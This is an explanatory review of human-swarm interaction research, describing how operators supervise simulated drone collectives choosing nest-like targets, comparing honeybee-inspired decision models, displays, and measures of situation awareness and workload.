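# How human operators supervise autonomous multi-agent collectives

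## The operator's task: supervising several collectives at once

A collective is a group of at least fifty simple robots or software agents that sense and communicate only locally but act as a unit. No member directs the others. The group's behaviour results from many small interactions, so a collective can grow without a redesign and keep working when some members fail. Engineers have proposed robotic collectives for search and rescue, environmental monitoring, disaster response and military protection. In most of these proposals, a person, the operator, supervises the robots remotely through a screen and may be responsible for several collectives at once.

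### How a collective chooses

Much of the engineering copies honeybees. In late spring, the queen and about half the workers of a strong colony leave the hive, cluster on a branch, and look for a new home. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes the process. Several hundred scouts search the surroundings while the other bees, up to 10,000 of them, stay still and save energy. A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, a figure-eight run whose angle and duration encode the direction and distance to the site. She may dance 100 circuits or more on her first return from an excellent cavity, but only a dozen or so after visiting a mediocre one. Bees that follow the dance inspect the site themselves before they dance for it.

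Scouts also perform about 15 fewer dance circuits after each trip. A scout that starts at 90 circuits therefore performs 315 in total (90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15), while one that starts at 30 performs 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total advertising, and because recruits go on to recruit others, a small difference in site quality can produce a large difference in the number of supporters. A scout may also give a stop signal to a bee dancing for a rival site. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a bee that receives several of these signals becomes uncommitted again.

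The swarm chooses a nest site by quorum, a level of agreement at which members stop deliberating and treat a site as chosen. For *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) watched swarms choose between two nest boxes on a nearly treeless island off Maine. The swarms began preparing to fly once 10 to 15 or more scouts had gathered at one box, and unanimity among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient. In a simulation by Seeley, Visscher and Passino, a low quorum led to quick decisions with many mistakes, while a high one led to slower, more accurate decisions.

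Roboticists have kept most of this but changed the terms. They call the problem a best-of-n decision, which means choosing the highest-valued of a finite set of n options. The cluster on the branch becomes the hub, where members meet and exchange opinions. They call a candidate site a target, and the share of members that favour it its support.

### Supervising instead of steering

A person steering a single robot gives it an instruction and sees whether the robot carries it out. Steering 200 robots this way would take roughly 200 times the work. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) draws on an earlier scheme that sorts robot teams by how much effort they demand of one person. In the least demanding class, the effort stays constant regardless of the number of robots, for example when someone drives one robot and the rest hold formation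 around it.

A collective is meant to save the operator similar effort without a lead robot. The operator changes the opinions of a few members, who then influence the rest through their interactions, with a delay and some randomness. The operator may also do nothing, since a collective with its own decision procedure will reach a choice unaided. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, describe the design problem as giving the operator enough control to meet the mission's objectives while preserving the swarm's tolerance of faults. A collective that simply obeyed would carry out every mistaken command.

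Cody (2018) points out in *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams* that most research on human-swarm interaction assumed the operator had near-perfect knowledge of the swarm and a communication link to all of its members. Cody's design has no such link. Commands go to the hub and affect only members there, and the operator learns of a target only after a member has found it and flown back.

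### The shared task

Four papers co-written by the roboticist Julie Adams used that design as a test bed, and they supply most of the evidence on how people do this job. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) compared decision procedures for the collectives; the journal version, *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection*, appeared in 2021. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) then compared two displays. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020; journal version 2022), by the same team, examined decision procedures and displays together. *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams, 2024) tested two redesigned displays.

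The task is much the same throughout. One operator supervises four collectives of 200 simulated drones each, spread over about 2 square kilometres of urban map. Each collective has to find the highest-valued target within 500 m of its hub. The hub then moves to the chosen target, and a second decision starts from the new location.

Cody and colleagues describe the layout in the most detail. The hubs start 600 m apart in a square so that their search ranges overlap. Each hub begins with four targets, 16 in total, at distances of 150, 250 or 350 m and with values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0, which the drones judge with a 10% error. A decision is easy when the best target is the closest to the hub and hard when it is the farthest away. The drones fly at 60 km/h, so a round trip takes about 18 seconds to a target 150 m away and about 42 seconds to one 350 m away. They can therefore check the nearest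 targets more than twice as often as the farthest, whatever the targets' values.

In the three earlier papers, a trial has an easy part and a hard part, each lasting roughly ten minutes and using 16 new targets. The operator is told to help each of the four collectives move to its highest-valued target twice in succession, and to keep any two from choosing the same target. If two collectives converge on a target, the first to arrive keeps it and the other returns to its old position, though both count as having made a decision.

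### One decision from discovery to move

At the start of a trial part, a collective's members are uncommitted, meaning that they explore outside the hub or wait inside it for recruiters. Suppose one member finds a target 150 m away, estimates its value and flies home. That member is now favouring the target, which appears on the operator's map as Target 4. Once two members have evaluated the target, its symbol turns green, and a brighter green means a higher value.

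Inside the hub, members that favour a target recruit uncommitted ones. They also sometimes fly back to reassess their target, and are more likely to drop it if its value is low. Supporters of different targets inhibit one another, much as bees do with stop signals. Suppose Target 4 has 40 supporters when another drone returns and reports Target 9, which is 350 m away and a brighter green. Without the operator's intervention, the collective may not switch to Target 9 in time.

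The operator has three commands for such a moment:

- *Investigate* adds support. In the three earlier papers it moves ten uncommitted members, 5% of the collective, into the favouring state for a target the operator picks. The operator can repeat it to add more.
- *Abandon* rules a target out. Members in the hub that favour the target become uncommitted again, and the collective ignores the target from then on. One command is enough, and the operator can cancel it later.
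- *Decide* commits the collective to a target. It is valid only when at least 30% of the members, 60 out of 200, already support that target.

In this example, a sensible operator would send several investigate commands for Target 9 and perhaps an abandon command for Target 4. The interface rejects errors it can detect, such as investigating a target that is out of range, abandoning one that has no value yet, or deciding too early, and displays the reason.

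When support for Target 9 is high enough, members enter the committed state. They stop weighing alternatives, stay in the hub and convert others on contact. A decide command commits just two members, 1% of the collective, who then convert the rest in the same way. After issuing that command, the operator can no longer influence the collective. Members then enter the executing state and fly to Target 9, and the hub moves with them. Target 9 disappears from the map, the members become uncommitted, and the next search begins with a new set of distances.

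### Three descriptions of the thresholds

How much support is "high enough" depends on which paper one reads.

| | Cody and colleagues | Roundtree and colleagues | Bhagat Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members commit without the operator | after 15 agreeing messages in a row | at 30% support (60 members) | at 50% support (100 members) |
| Members start executing | after further runs of agreeing messages | at 50% support (100 members) | when about 50% of members are committed |
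| Decide command becomes valid | at 30% support | at 30% support | at 30% support |
| Members moved by one investigate command | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Cody's and Roundtree's accounts of quorum detection are reasonably consistent. No drone can count the other 199, so each keeps a record of the last 15 messages it has received in the hub. If all 15 come from drones in the same state that support the same target, the drone treats this as a quorum, changes state and clears its record. Roundtree and colleagues describe quorum detection as a way to estimate when 30% of the collective has identified the best target.

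A short calculation shows how strict the rule is. If a share *p* of the messages backs one target, and each message is independent, the chance that 15 in a row back it is *p*<sup>15</sup>, which is about 21% when *p* is 0.9, 3.5% when it is 0.8, and 0.003% when it is 0.5. The share of messages is not the same as the share of members, because sixty supporters can dominate the exchanges in the hub while most of the other 140 drones are out exploring. The percentages are therefore approximate, and the tipping point comes somewhat earlier in some runs than in others.

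The 2024 figures are harder to reconcile with the rest. Bhagat Smith and colleagues give 20 members per investigate command for both the earlier interface and their own, but the papers on the earlier interface give ten. Either the simulator changed between studies or one of the descriptions is wrong. The difference affects what a decide command is for. If members start committing by themselves at 30%, the command becomes available just as they begin, and mostly speeds up a choice already under way. If they don't start until 50%, the operator has a margin of 40 members in which to make the choice first.

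### Who took part

Some of the four papers share participants. Cody and colleagues recruited 28 operators from Vanderbilt University and the surrounding area, 15 women and 13 men, most of them aged 18 to 30. Each completed three trials on the group-symbol display, which draws one symbol per collective and none for its members. The trials differed in the decision procedure: an original model based on bees, a bias-reducing model that compensates for distance, and an operator-dependent model that cannot build agreement by itself.

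For the display comparison, Roundtree and colleagues recruited 33 people at Oregon State University and excluded five, four because of software failures and one because of an inconsistent procedure. The remaining 28 used the individual-robot display, which draws every drone. The researchers then reanalysed the data from Cody's 28 operators and compared the two groups, for a total of 56 people. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* uses the same 56, this time with both the bias-reducing and the operator-dependent models. Agreement among these three papers is much weaker evidence than a replication because they largely draw on the same sessions.

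Another weakness of the display comparison is that participants were not randomly assigned to a display, because each university used a different one. The groups were broadly similar, with mean scores of 12.4 at Oregon State and 10.9 at Vanderbilt on a 24-point test of spatial reasoning, but their practice differed. Everyone at Oregon State used the bias-reducing model in their first trial, while half the operators at Vanderbilt completed a full trial with the original model before using it. That extra experience could explain some of any advantage for the group-symbol display.

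Bhagat Smith and colleagues report recruiting 25 new participants, with a mean age of almost 37, although their breakdowns by gender and by education each add up to 24. Everyone used both redesigned displays, Simple and Informed, so those two can be compared fairly. For the older group-symbol display, they relied on data from earlier experiments, in which the task was easier because targets disappeared as collectives occupied them. A second decision in those experiments could involve only three options, while the 2024 version always offered at least four. Any comparison between old and new displays therefore mixes the effect of the design with the effects of different people and a harder task.

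None of the four papers reports recruiting professional drone operators. Cody's participants had a five-minute scripted introduction and five minutes of practice before each trial, so the results describe intelligent beginners.

### Where the time pressure comes from

The experimenters set no limit on how long a decision could take, so an operator could in principle have studied one collective at leisure. In the display studies, each part of a trial ended after eight decisions, two per collective, or after six if it had run past ten minutes.

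All four collectives start searching at the same moment and progress together. Cody and colleagues found that decisions made with the bias-reducing model took just under four minutes on average, including the flight to the target. At that pace, four collectives complete about one decision a minute, and because they start together, their critical moments may well come close together.

The experimenters also interrupted operators with questions about the state of the collectives, such as which one would decide next. The first question came 50 seconds into the trial and the others followed at one-minute intervals, with twelve per trial in the earlier experiments. The questions measured how well operators understood the situation, but they were also a second task that took attention away from commands about as often as decisions were due.

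The collectives' autonomy puts the most pressure on the operator. Once support for a target passes the threshold, members commit and move whether or not the operator has looked. While attending to one collective, the operator can miss the chance to correct another that is about to settle on a poor target close to its hub. The operator-dependent model removes this risk because its collectives do not move without a decide command, but a collective that is ready to move must then wait for the operator's attention.

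## Dividing the decision between the collective and the operator

How much of a decision an operator can leave to a collective depends on how well the collective chooses on its own, which depends on the rules its members follow. Cody and colleagues compared three sets of rules: the original, bias-reducing and operator-dependent models.

### How the original model reaches a choice

*A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (Reina, Valentini and colleagues, 2015) turned biologists' equations for honeybee swarms into rules that a single robot can follow. The original model adapts those rules. Its members can exchange opinions only inside the hub. They leave it about nine times as readily as they return, so only about 20 out of 200 are inside at any moment.

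In the formulas below, *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the value of target *i* on a scale from 0 to 1, *N*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of members that favour it, and *N* is the size of the collective.

1. **Discovery.** An uncommitted member wanders outside the hub. If it comes across a target, it flies home favouring that target. Nearby targets are easier to find.
2. **Recruitment.** Members that favour target *i* convert an uncommitted member in the hub with probability *v*<sub>*i*</sub>*N*<sub>*i*</sub> / *N*. The recruit flies out to assess the target before it recruits anyone else.
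3. **Inhibition.** Supporters of rival targets can make a member give up target *i*. The probability is the sum of *v*<sub>*j*</sub>*N*<sub>*j*</sub> / *N* over every other target *j*. The inhibited member becomes uncommitted and goes back to exploring.
4. **Abandonment.** A member reassessing its target may drop it, with a probability proportional to 1/*v*<sub>*i*</sub>. It is therefore 1.43 times as likely to drop a target worth 0.7 as one worth 1.0.
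5. **Quorum detection.** A run of 15 matching messages commits the member and ends its deliberation.

Reina and colleagues combine the first four processes in one equation. If *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of members that favour target *i* and *u* is the uncommitted share, then

rate of change of *x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *γ*<sub>*i*</sub>*u* − *α*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *ρ*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>*u* − Σ *σ*<sub>*j*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>

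The Greek letters are the rates of discovery, abandonment, recruitment and inhibition, and the sum runs over the rival targets. The recruitment term contains *x*<sub>*i*</sub> itself, so the more support a target has, the faster that support grows, until the uncommitted members run out. The inhibition term breaks ties by letting a small random lead for one target reduce support for the other. Without it, two equally good targets could each hold half the collective indefinitely.

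Cody and colleagues added the quorum step and further states after it because their collectives have to act on the choice as well as agree on it. A committed member waits for another run of 15 matching messages before it prepares to leave. It then sets off after a further run, or after a silence as long as 15 messages would take. The silence rule keeps the last few members in an emptying hub from waiting for messages that will never come.

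### Why distance distorts the choice

Distance affects both recruitment and inhibition, although it appears in neither formula, because a member can recruit or inhibit only while it is in the hub. Cody uses the term "environmental bias" for the resulting tendency to favour options that are easy to find, evaluate and reach.

Take Target 4 and Target 9 from the earlier example. Suppose Target 4 is worth 0.7 and lies 150 m from the hub, Target 9 is worth 1.0 and lies 350 m away, and each has 20 supporters out of 200. The recruitment formula gives 0.7 × 20/200 = 0.07 for Target 4 and 1.0 × 20/200 = 0.10 for Target 9, so the better target should win. But the round trip takes 18 seconds to Target 4 and 42 seconds to Target 9. Dividing recruitment strength by trip time gives a rough measure of recruitment per second:

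- Target 4: 0.07 / 18 ≈ 0.0039
- Target 9: 0.10 / 42 ≈ 0.0024

The worse target recruits about 60% faster, and every new recruit widens the gap. With equal support, a target at 350 m would have to be worth 2.33 times as much as one at 150 m to recruit as fast. Values in the experiments ranged from 0.7 to 1.0, a ratio of at most 1.43, so by this estimate the best target could not overtake the nearest one from an equal start.

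It would seldom get an equal start either. Cody and colleagues fitted a curve to fifty simulated searches, giving the chance of finding a target at distance *d* as proportional to *e*<sup>−0.29*d*</sup>/*d*. They do not give the unit of *d*, but the curve yields sensible values only if the unit is about 100 m. If so, members find a target at 150 m about four times as often as an equally valuable one at 350 m.

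The bias is strong partly because of how Cody's team adapted the rules. Reina and colleagues had simulated a similar choice, with 500 agents deciding between a target worth 0.7 at 1.5 m and one worth 1.0 at 2.5 m. Their agents converged on the better, more distant target. The agents moved at a centimetre per second and stayed away from the hub for about 1,000 seconds on average, whichever target they favoured. Round trips of 300 and 500 seconds fitted within that period, so travel time hardly mattered, and the remaining bias came mainly from quicker discovery. In Cody's version, members return as soon as the trip allows, which makes better use of fast drones but means that travel time affects the outcome. The original model's poor results on distant targets therefore apply to this adaptation, and Reina's design might have done better.

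### How the bias-reducing model corrects for distance

The bias-reducing model has two corrections, which Cody and colleagues call interaction frequency modulation and interaction delay.

*Interaction frequency* makes supporters of distant targets more active while they are in the hub. The model multiplies their recruitment and inhibition by

*M*<sub>*i*</sub> = target distance / minimum target distance

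so that the probability of recruitment becomes *M*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>*N*<sub>*i*</sub> / *N*, and each term in the inhibition sum changes in the same way. With a minimum distance of 150 m, the multiplier is 1 for Target 4 and 350/150 = 2.33 for Target 9. Target 4 stays at about 0.0039 per second, while Target 9 rises to 2.33 × 0.10 / 42 ≈ 0.0056 and takes the lead. That lead is 43%, exactly the ratio of the two values. Trip time and the multiplier both grow in proportion to distance, so they cancel, and only value and the number of supporters still count.

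*Interaction delay* holds back supporters of nearby targets. A member that returns from reassessing a target enters a waiting state, in which rivals can inhibit it but it does not yet recruit. The average wait is (*τ*<sub>max</sub> − *τ*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *τ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the round trip time to its target and *τ*<sub>max</sub> is the longest possible one. A round trip to the edge of the 500 m search range takes 60 seconds. If that is the longest trip, a supporter of Target 4 waits (60 − 18) / 0.7 = 60 seconds, and a supporter of Target 9 waits (60 − 42) / 1.0 = 18 seconds. If both targets were worth 1.0, trip and wait would total 60 seconds for each. A similar wait after the first discovery offsets the head start of targets that members find early.

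According to Roundtree and colleagues, the delay makes the collective choose the best target more often, and the higher interaction frequency recovers some of the time lost to the delay. However, the delay slows support for every nearby target, including those that are the best. Both corrections also need a minimum or maximum distance for comparison, so someone has to tell the drones in advance how far away targets may lie.

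### What the collectives achieved alone

Cody and colleagues first ran the original and bias-reducing models without human operators. They used 28 trial layouts, ran each one ten times per model and averaged the runs. The table compares those results with those from the later experiment with 28 operators. Times include the flight to the chosen target.

| | Success, easy | Success, hard | Minutes, easy | Minutes, hard |
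|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, alone | 70.5% | 6.8% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Bias-reducing model, alone | 76.7% | 64.0% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Original model with operator | 95.3% | 56.3% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Bias-reducing model with operator | 94.4% | 81.4% | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Operator-dependent model | 95.9% | 88.5% | 4.7 | 6.2 |

On hard decisions, the original model almost always failed. Its collectives quickly settled on a poor target nearby, even when a member had already discovered the best one, and the few correct choices tended to take longer. The bias-reducing model chose correctly in almost two-thirds of hard decisions, but on easy decisions it took almost two minutes longer than the original model and succeeded only slightly more often.

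Cody and colleagues report that the bias-reducing model was "57% more accurate" on hard decisions, and *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* repeats the figure. This is a difference in percentage points (64.0 minus 6.8), and the model was right more than nine times as often. The reported 25% gain on hard decisions when operators were supervising is also in percentage points (81.4 minus 56.3), equivalent to a relative gain of about 45%.

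### What the operators added

Half of the 28 operators used the original model first and half used the bias-reducing model first, so practice should not favour either model. Operators raised the success rate on both easy and hard decisions with both models. An operator can compare the brightness of every target on the map, while each drone has only its own estimate of one target and the information it receives in the hub.

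Operators helped each model differently. On hard decisions, the original model decided too quickly, and operators slowed it by a minute on average while they built support for the better target. The bias-reducing model usually moved toward the better target, but slowly. Operators cut more than a minute from its hard decisions and made them more accurate.

Even so, operators could not fully make up for the weaker rules. On hard decisions, the original model reached 56% accuracy with a supervisor, while the bias-reducing model reached 64% without one. The supervised collectives were about a minute and a half faster, but an engineer who cares mostly about accuracy on distant targets would gain more from better rules than from a supervisor.

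Good rules also made the outcome depend less on who was supervising. With the original model, operators who sent commands more often succeeded more often on hard decisions (a correlation of 0.58), and those with better spatial reasoning did somewhat better too (0.36). Cody and colleagues found neither relationship with the bias-reducing model. They describe this as fault tolerance, since a distracted or inexperienced operator does less damage. The correlations can't establish that sending more commands caused more success, because a slower decision also gives the operator more time to notice the problem and act. But they fit the simulations, in which the original model needed an operator's help on hard decisions and the bias-reducing model often did not.

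Operators sent few commands, averaging 0.57 per minute of each decision with the original model, 0.66 with the bias-reducing model and 1.33 with the operator-dependent one. Most were investigate commands. Roundtree and colleagues found that operators using the bias-reducing model on the group-symbol display sent an average of 1.8 investigate commands and 0.5 decide commands per decision, so the collective committed without a decide command in roughly half of the decisions.

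Cody and colleagues also counted interventions, meaning abandon commands against a target that already had at least 10% support. They report 4.8 per operator over twelve decisions with the original model, 2.2 with the bias-reducing model and 5.0 with the operator-dependent model, and conclude that operators were less than half as likely to override the bias-reducing model as the original. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's rate of 0.02 abandon commands per minute, which comes to about one per operator over twelve decisions of three to four minutes each. There cannot be more interventions than abandon commands, so either the two measures cover different things or one of them is wrong. The success rates and decision times are better evidence for the bias-reducing model.

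### Making the operator indispensable

The operator-dependent model involves the operator in every decision by switching off recruitment and inhibition during deliberation. Members still search for targets and report back, but support for a target grows only when members find it themselves or the operator sends investigate commands.

On the group-symbol display, this gave the highest success rate of the three models, 92.9% across all decisions compared with 88.4% for the bias-reducing model. Roundtree and colleagues conclude that requiring operators to influence the task improved performance because it kept them "in-the-loop", while operators of the bias-reducing model supervised and corrected. They compared the two models on both displays, so their results can be used to test that explanation.

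| | Success, all | Success, hard | Minutes, all | Investigate commands per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-symbol display, bias-reducing | 88.4% | 81.4% | 3.97 | 1.8 |
| Group-symbol display, operator-dependent | 92.9% | 88.5% | 5.32 | 4.7 |
| Individual-robot display, bias-reducing | 75.0% | 66.2% | 4.32 | 2.1 |
| Individual-robot display, operator-dependent | 75.3% | 60.6% | 5.67 | 8.7 |

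On the individual-robot display, the advantage disappears. The overall rates work out to 253 correct choices out of 336 with the operator-dependent model and 252 out of 336 with the bias-reducing one. On hard decisions the operator-dependent model did slightly worse, but not significantly so in statistical terms. These operators were just as involved as those on the other display and sent almost twice as many investigate commands. If involvement by itself improved decisions, it should have helped them too.

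Even on the group-symbol display, the evidence is thin. Cody and colleagues found no significant difference in success between the two models. Roundtree and colleagues, analysing the same sessions with a different test, found a significant difference across all decisions, but not for easy or hard decisions separately. Operators made 312 correct decisions with one model and 297 with the other. Comparing the two proportions directly gives a *p*-value just under 0.05, but this treats each operator's twelve decisions as if they came from twelve different people. Cody's test was stricter because it corrected for the many pairs of conditions being compared.

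The order of the trials also favoured the operator-dependent model. Everyone used it last, and on the group-symbol display its easy part always came before its hard part, so those operators had been supervising collectives for about 50 minutes when they reached its hard decisions. Practice may therefore explain some or all of the 4.5-point advantage. After the first move, the difficulty of the next decision depends on where the collective has ended up, and the operators happened to face fewer hard decisions with the operator-dependent model (139) than with the bias-reducing one (156). Adjusting for this difference removes about 0.7 of the 4.5 points.

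Participants also used the operator-dependent model second on the individual-robot display, after the bias-reducing model, so practice should have favoured it there too, but it brought no gain. The two displays were tested with different participants at different universities, so no firm conclusion is possible. A plausible explanation is that compulsory involvement helps only when operators can tell which target is best and how much support it has.

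The success rate may also exaggerate what is at stake, because it counts a near miss and a serious mistake as equal failures. Roundtree and colleagues also report the average value of the targets that the collectives chose, from a set whose values ranged from 67 to 100. On the group-symbol display, the average was 92.1 with the bias-reducing model and 92.2 with the operator-dependent one. On the individual-robot display, it was 90.3 with the bias-reducing model and 89.5 with the operator-dependent one. These differences would hardly matter in a mission where the second-best landing site is nearly as good as the best.

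The difference in time is much clearer. The operator-dependent model took 81 seconds longer per decision than the bias-reducing model on both displays, an increase of about a third. This is partly because an operator starting with no supporters would have to send six investigate commands to reach the 60 that a decide command needs. Operators averaged 4.7 on the group-symbol display, which suggests that members' own discoveries supplied the remaining supporters.

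Despite the extra work, Cody's operators gave the operator-dependent model the lowest scores for mental demand (16.5, against 23.6 for the bias-reducing model) and time pressure (7.5 against 10.9) on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate the demands of a task. Collectives in the operator-dependent model wait for instructions, so operators don't have to work out what a collective is about to do or rush to stop it. Practice could again partly explain the lower scores.

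In the experiments, allowing a person to step in improved decisions substantially with both self-deciding models, but requiring the person to build agreement in every decision added a few points of success at best and made every decision slower. With four collectives and a reasonably accurate procedure, it makes more sense for the operator to let the collectives decide on their own and watch for the cases they handle badly. The operator can often spot these cases on the map, because decisions are hard when the brightest target is far from the hub.

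### Autonomy in other swarm tasks

The right amount of involvement also varied in other experiments. Roundtree and colleagues describe one in which operators guided a foraging swarm. The swarm did best with no operator in simple environments, but in complex ones it did best when the operator could select and redirect a subgroup. In another experiment, people helped a swarm spread through various environments, either by letting a dispersion algorithm run or by setting destinations themselves. The swarm needed help where there were many obstacles and narrow passages, but operators who intervened too much prevented the algorithm from working, and performance fell.

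The closest comparison is an earlier best-of-n experiment in which operators placed beacons to attract a colony's members towards particular areas. Low operator influence gave high performance when information about the sites was reliable, but high influence worked best when it was inaccurate or incomplete. The drones in Cody's simulations misjudged values by only 10%, and the map combined many of their estimates, so those conditions were closer to the reliable case. Noisier sensors might justify a larger role for the operator, but only if the operator had another source of information, because an operator who saw only the drones' reports would inherit their errors.

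*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for herding, where a person influences a swarm through a helper robot. Direct remote control gave participants the most authority but required more of their attention. Choosing from ready-made manoeuvres was more efficient and could make the herding more robust. Participants asked for a mix in which the manoeuvres would run automatically and the user could take direct control if the swarm split or scattered.

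## Measuring how well an operator supervises

A success rate measures the operator and the collectives together. Even without an operator, the bias-reducing model chose correctly in 64% of hard decisions. To isolate the operator's contribution, an evaluator should measure the outcome first, then what the operator understood and how demanding the work was, and last what the operator did on the screen. The later measures help explain the outcome but can't substitute for measuring it. An operator who answers more questions correctly is a better supervisor only if the collectives also reach better targets, or reach them sooner or with less effort.

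*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) sorts the possible measures into five groups: mission performance, interaction, mission complexity, the swarm's automation and the state of the human. One measure it describes, neglect tolerance, is the time a robot can go without attention before its error passes a set limit. It would suit this task, because an operator with four collectives usually neglects three of them. An evaluator could hide one collective for 30, 60 or 90 seconds and record how often it settles on a poor target during that time.

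### Outcomes

Selection success rate comes first because operators are told to move each collective to its highest-valued target. A collective can miss the best target either because no member had found it when the collective committed, or because the operator let the collective pass it over when it was already on the map. The second is a much clearer failure of supervision. An evaluator can tell the two apart by logging when each target first appears on the map.

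The value of the chosen target shows how serious a mistake was, but an average value is hard to interpret without knowing what else was available. After a collective's first move, the best target in range may be worth 100 or only 85. A better measure is the value lost:

value lost = value of the best available target − value of the chosen target

A correct choice loses nothing, a near miss loses a few points, and a serious mistake can lose 30.

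Decision time needs a clear end point. Cody and colleagues include flight time in their measure, so choosing a target 350 m away takes 12 seconds longer than choosing one 150 m away, even if the deliberation took the same time. Separate timestamps for discovery, commitment, the operator's command, departure and arrival would distinguish deliberation from travel.

A fast decision isn't necessarily a good one either. When the original model ran without an operator, easy decisions were less often correct when they took longer (a correlation of −0.37), but hard decisions were more often correct (0.44). Supporters of a distant target need time to build agreement, while a long delay in choosing a nearby one suggests that something has gone wrong. The correlation across all decisions was −0.54, which hides the benefit of waiting on hard ones. Evaluators should therefore report speed and success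 separately for each level of difficulty.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined these as three levels, and the collective experiments used questions, called probes, for each:

- *Perception* is noticing the relevant objects and their properties. A sample probe is "What collectives are investigating Target 3?"
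- *Comprehension* is grasping what those facts mean for the task, as in "Which target is the best choice for Collective III?"
- *Projection* is anticipating what comes next, as in "Which collective will make the next decision?"

The score is the percentage of correct answers. It is coarse because each operator received only about three projection probes per trial, and one answer could change the projection score by about 33 points. Guessing also helps more on some projection probes than on others. An operator who guesses has a 25% chance of correctly naming which of four collectives will decide next, but a 50% chance of correctly answering "Will support for Target 1 decrease?"

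Assigning a question to a level is also partly a matter of judgement. Roundtree and colleagues class "Which Collective has achieved a majority support for Target 7?" as comprehension, although an operator can read the answer from an information window. A difference in results between two levels may therefore come from how the evaluator sorted the questions.

#### Probes during the task

In these experiments, the collectives kept moving and the display stayed visible while the operator answered. An operator who answered correctly may therefore have already known the answer or looked it up. Both abilities matter to a supervisor, and recording the time to answer helps tell them apart. Most probes depended on numbers in the information windows, which may have led operators to keep more windows open than the task required.

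The scores are harder to interpret because answering the probes was also a second task. An operator may miss a probe through poor awareness or through lack of time to answer it. Cody and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Projection was most accurate with the bias-reducing model, and they suggest that the model may have made the collectives easier to predict or left operators more time to answer the probes.

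Live probes interrupt operators, and they did so more often on the group-symbol display than on the individual-robot display. With the bias-reducing model, operators were in the middle of an action at 47% of probes on the group-symbol display and 13% on the individual-robot display. With the operator-dependent model, the figures were 67% and 28%. Any comparison of the displays therefore includes this difference in interruptions. Their effect on accuracy is unclear, because the few correlations that Roundtree and colleagues found were weak and included both positive and negative values, from −0.33 to 0.24.

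The paper also reports that operators completed about 99% of interrupted actions, but this figure probably uses the wrong denominator. On the individual-robot display with the bias-reducing model, 13.47% of the 334 probes interrupted an action, which is 45 interruptions. No whole number out of 45 gives the reported 98.8%, but 330 out of 334 does. If the calculation counted every uninterrupted probe as a completed action, operators left 4 of the 45 interrupted actions unfinished, and the completion rate was 91%. The same correction gives 97% on the group-symbol display.

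#### Probes with the display frozen

An alternative is to pause the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screen, ask the operator several questions and then resume. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Operators can't look up the answers, and the collectives don't drift towards a bad choice while the operators respond.

However, freezing the task to question operators tests their memory as well as their awareness. An operator has no reason to memorise that Target 9 has 47 supporters when a window shows the number, and would do badly on a question about it. The pause also relieves the time pressure that makes the job difficult, and perhaps gives operators a chance to plan. Frozen probes work best for things an operator should keep in mind, such as which collective is closest to committing and which is heading for a poor target.

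#### Self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks operators to rate themselves after a trial. The short version used here has three ratings from 1 to 7:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation required, and supply is how much the operator had to give. Scores range from −5 to 13. An operator who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 scores 3. If demand falls to 3, the score doubles to 6 although understanding has not changed. Evaluators should therefore report the three ratings as well as the score.

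The formula is easy to misread. It gives a negative score only when demand exceeds supply by more than the rating for understanding. An overloaded operator might well choose ratings of 2 for understanding, 6 for demand and 3 for supply, which give −1. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree and colleagues call one operator's score of −1 unexpected because they reverse the condition and write that a negative score requires supply to exceed demand.

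The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) doesn't interrupt operators, but they can't report what they failed to notice. Cody and colleagues found no significant difference in SART scores between three decision models. The average was 6.0 with the original model, 6.7 with the bias-reducing model and 6.4 with the operator-dependent model. Accuracy on projection probes did differ, at 79%, 90% and 77% respectively. Either operators were unaware of the difference or the small number of probes exaggerated it. SART is best used alongside the probes, as a measure of operators' confidence.

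### Workload

The NASA Task Load Index has six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the standard weighted procedure, an operator rates each from 0 to 100, then picks which subscale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. A subscale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, from 0 to 5.

weighted subscale score = rating × weight / 15

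The six weighted scores add up to an overall score from 0 to 100. A rating of 75 for mental demand with a weight of 4 contributes 20 points. No subscale can contribute more than 33.3 points, so the mental demand scores given earlier are out of 33.3, not 100.

A weighted score combines how demanding something was with how much it mattered to the operator. If two operators both rate time pressure at 60, but one gives it a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 5, it adds 4 points to the first operator's score and 20 to the second's. Publishing the unweighted ratings as well would show whether a change in the score came from the ratings or the weights.

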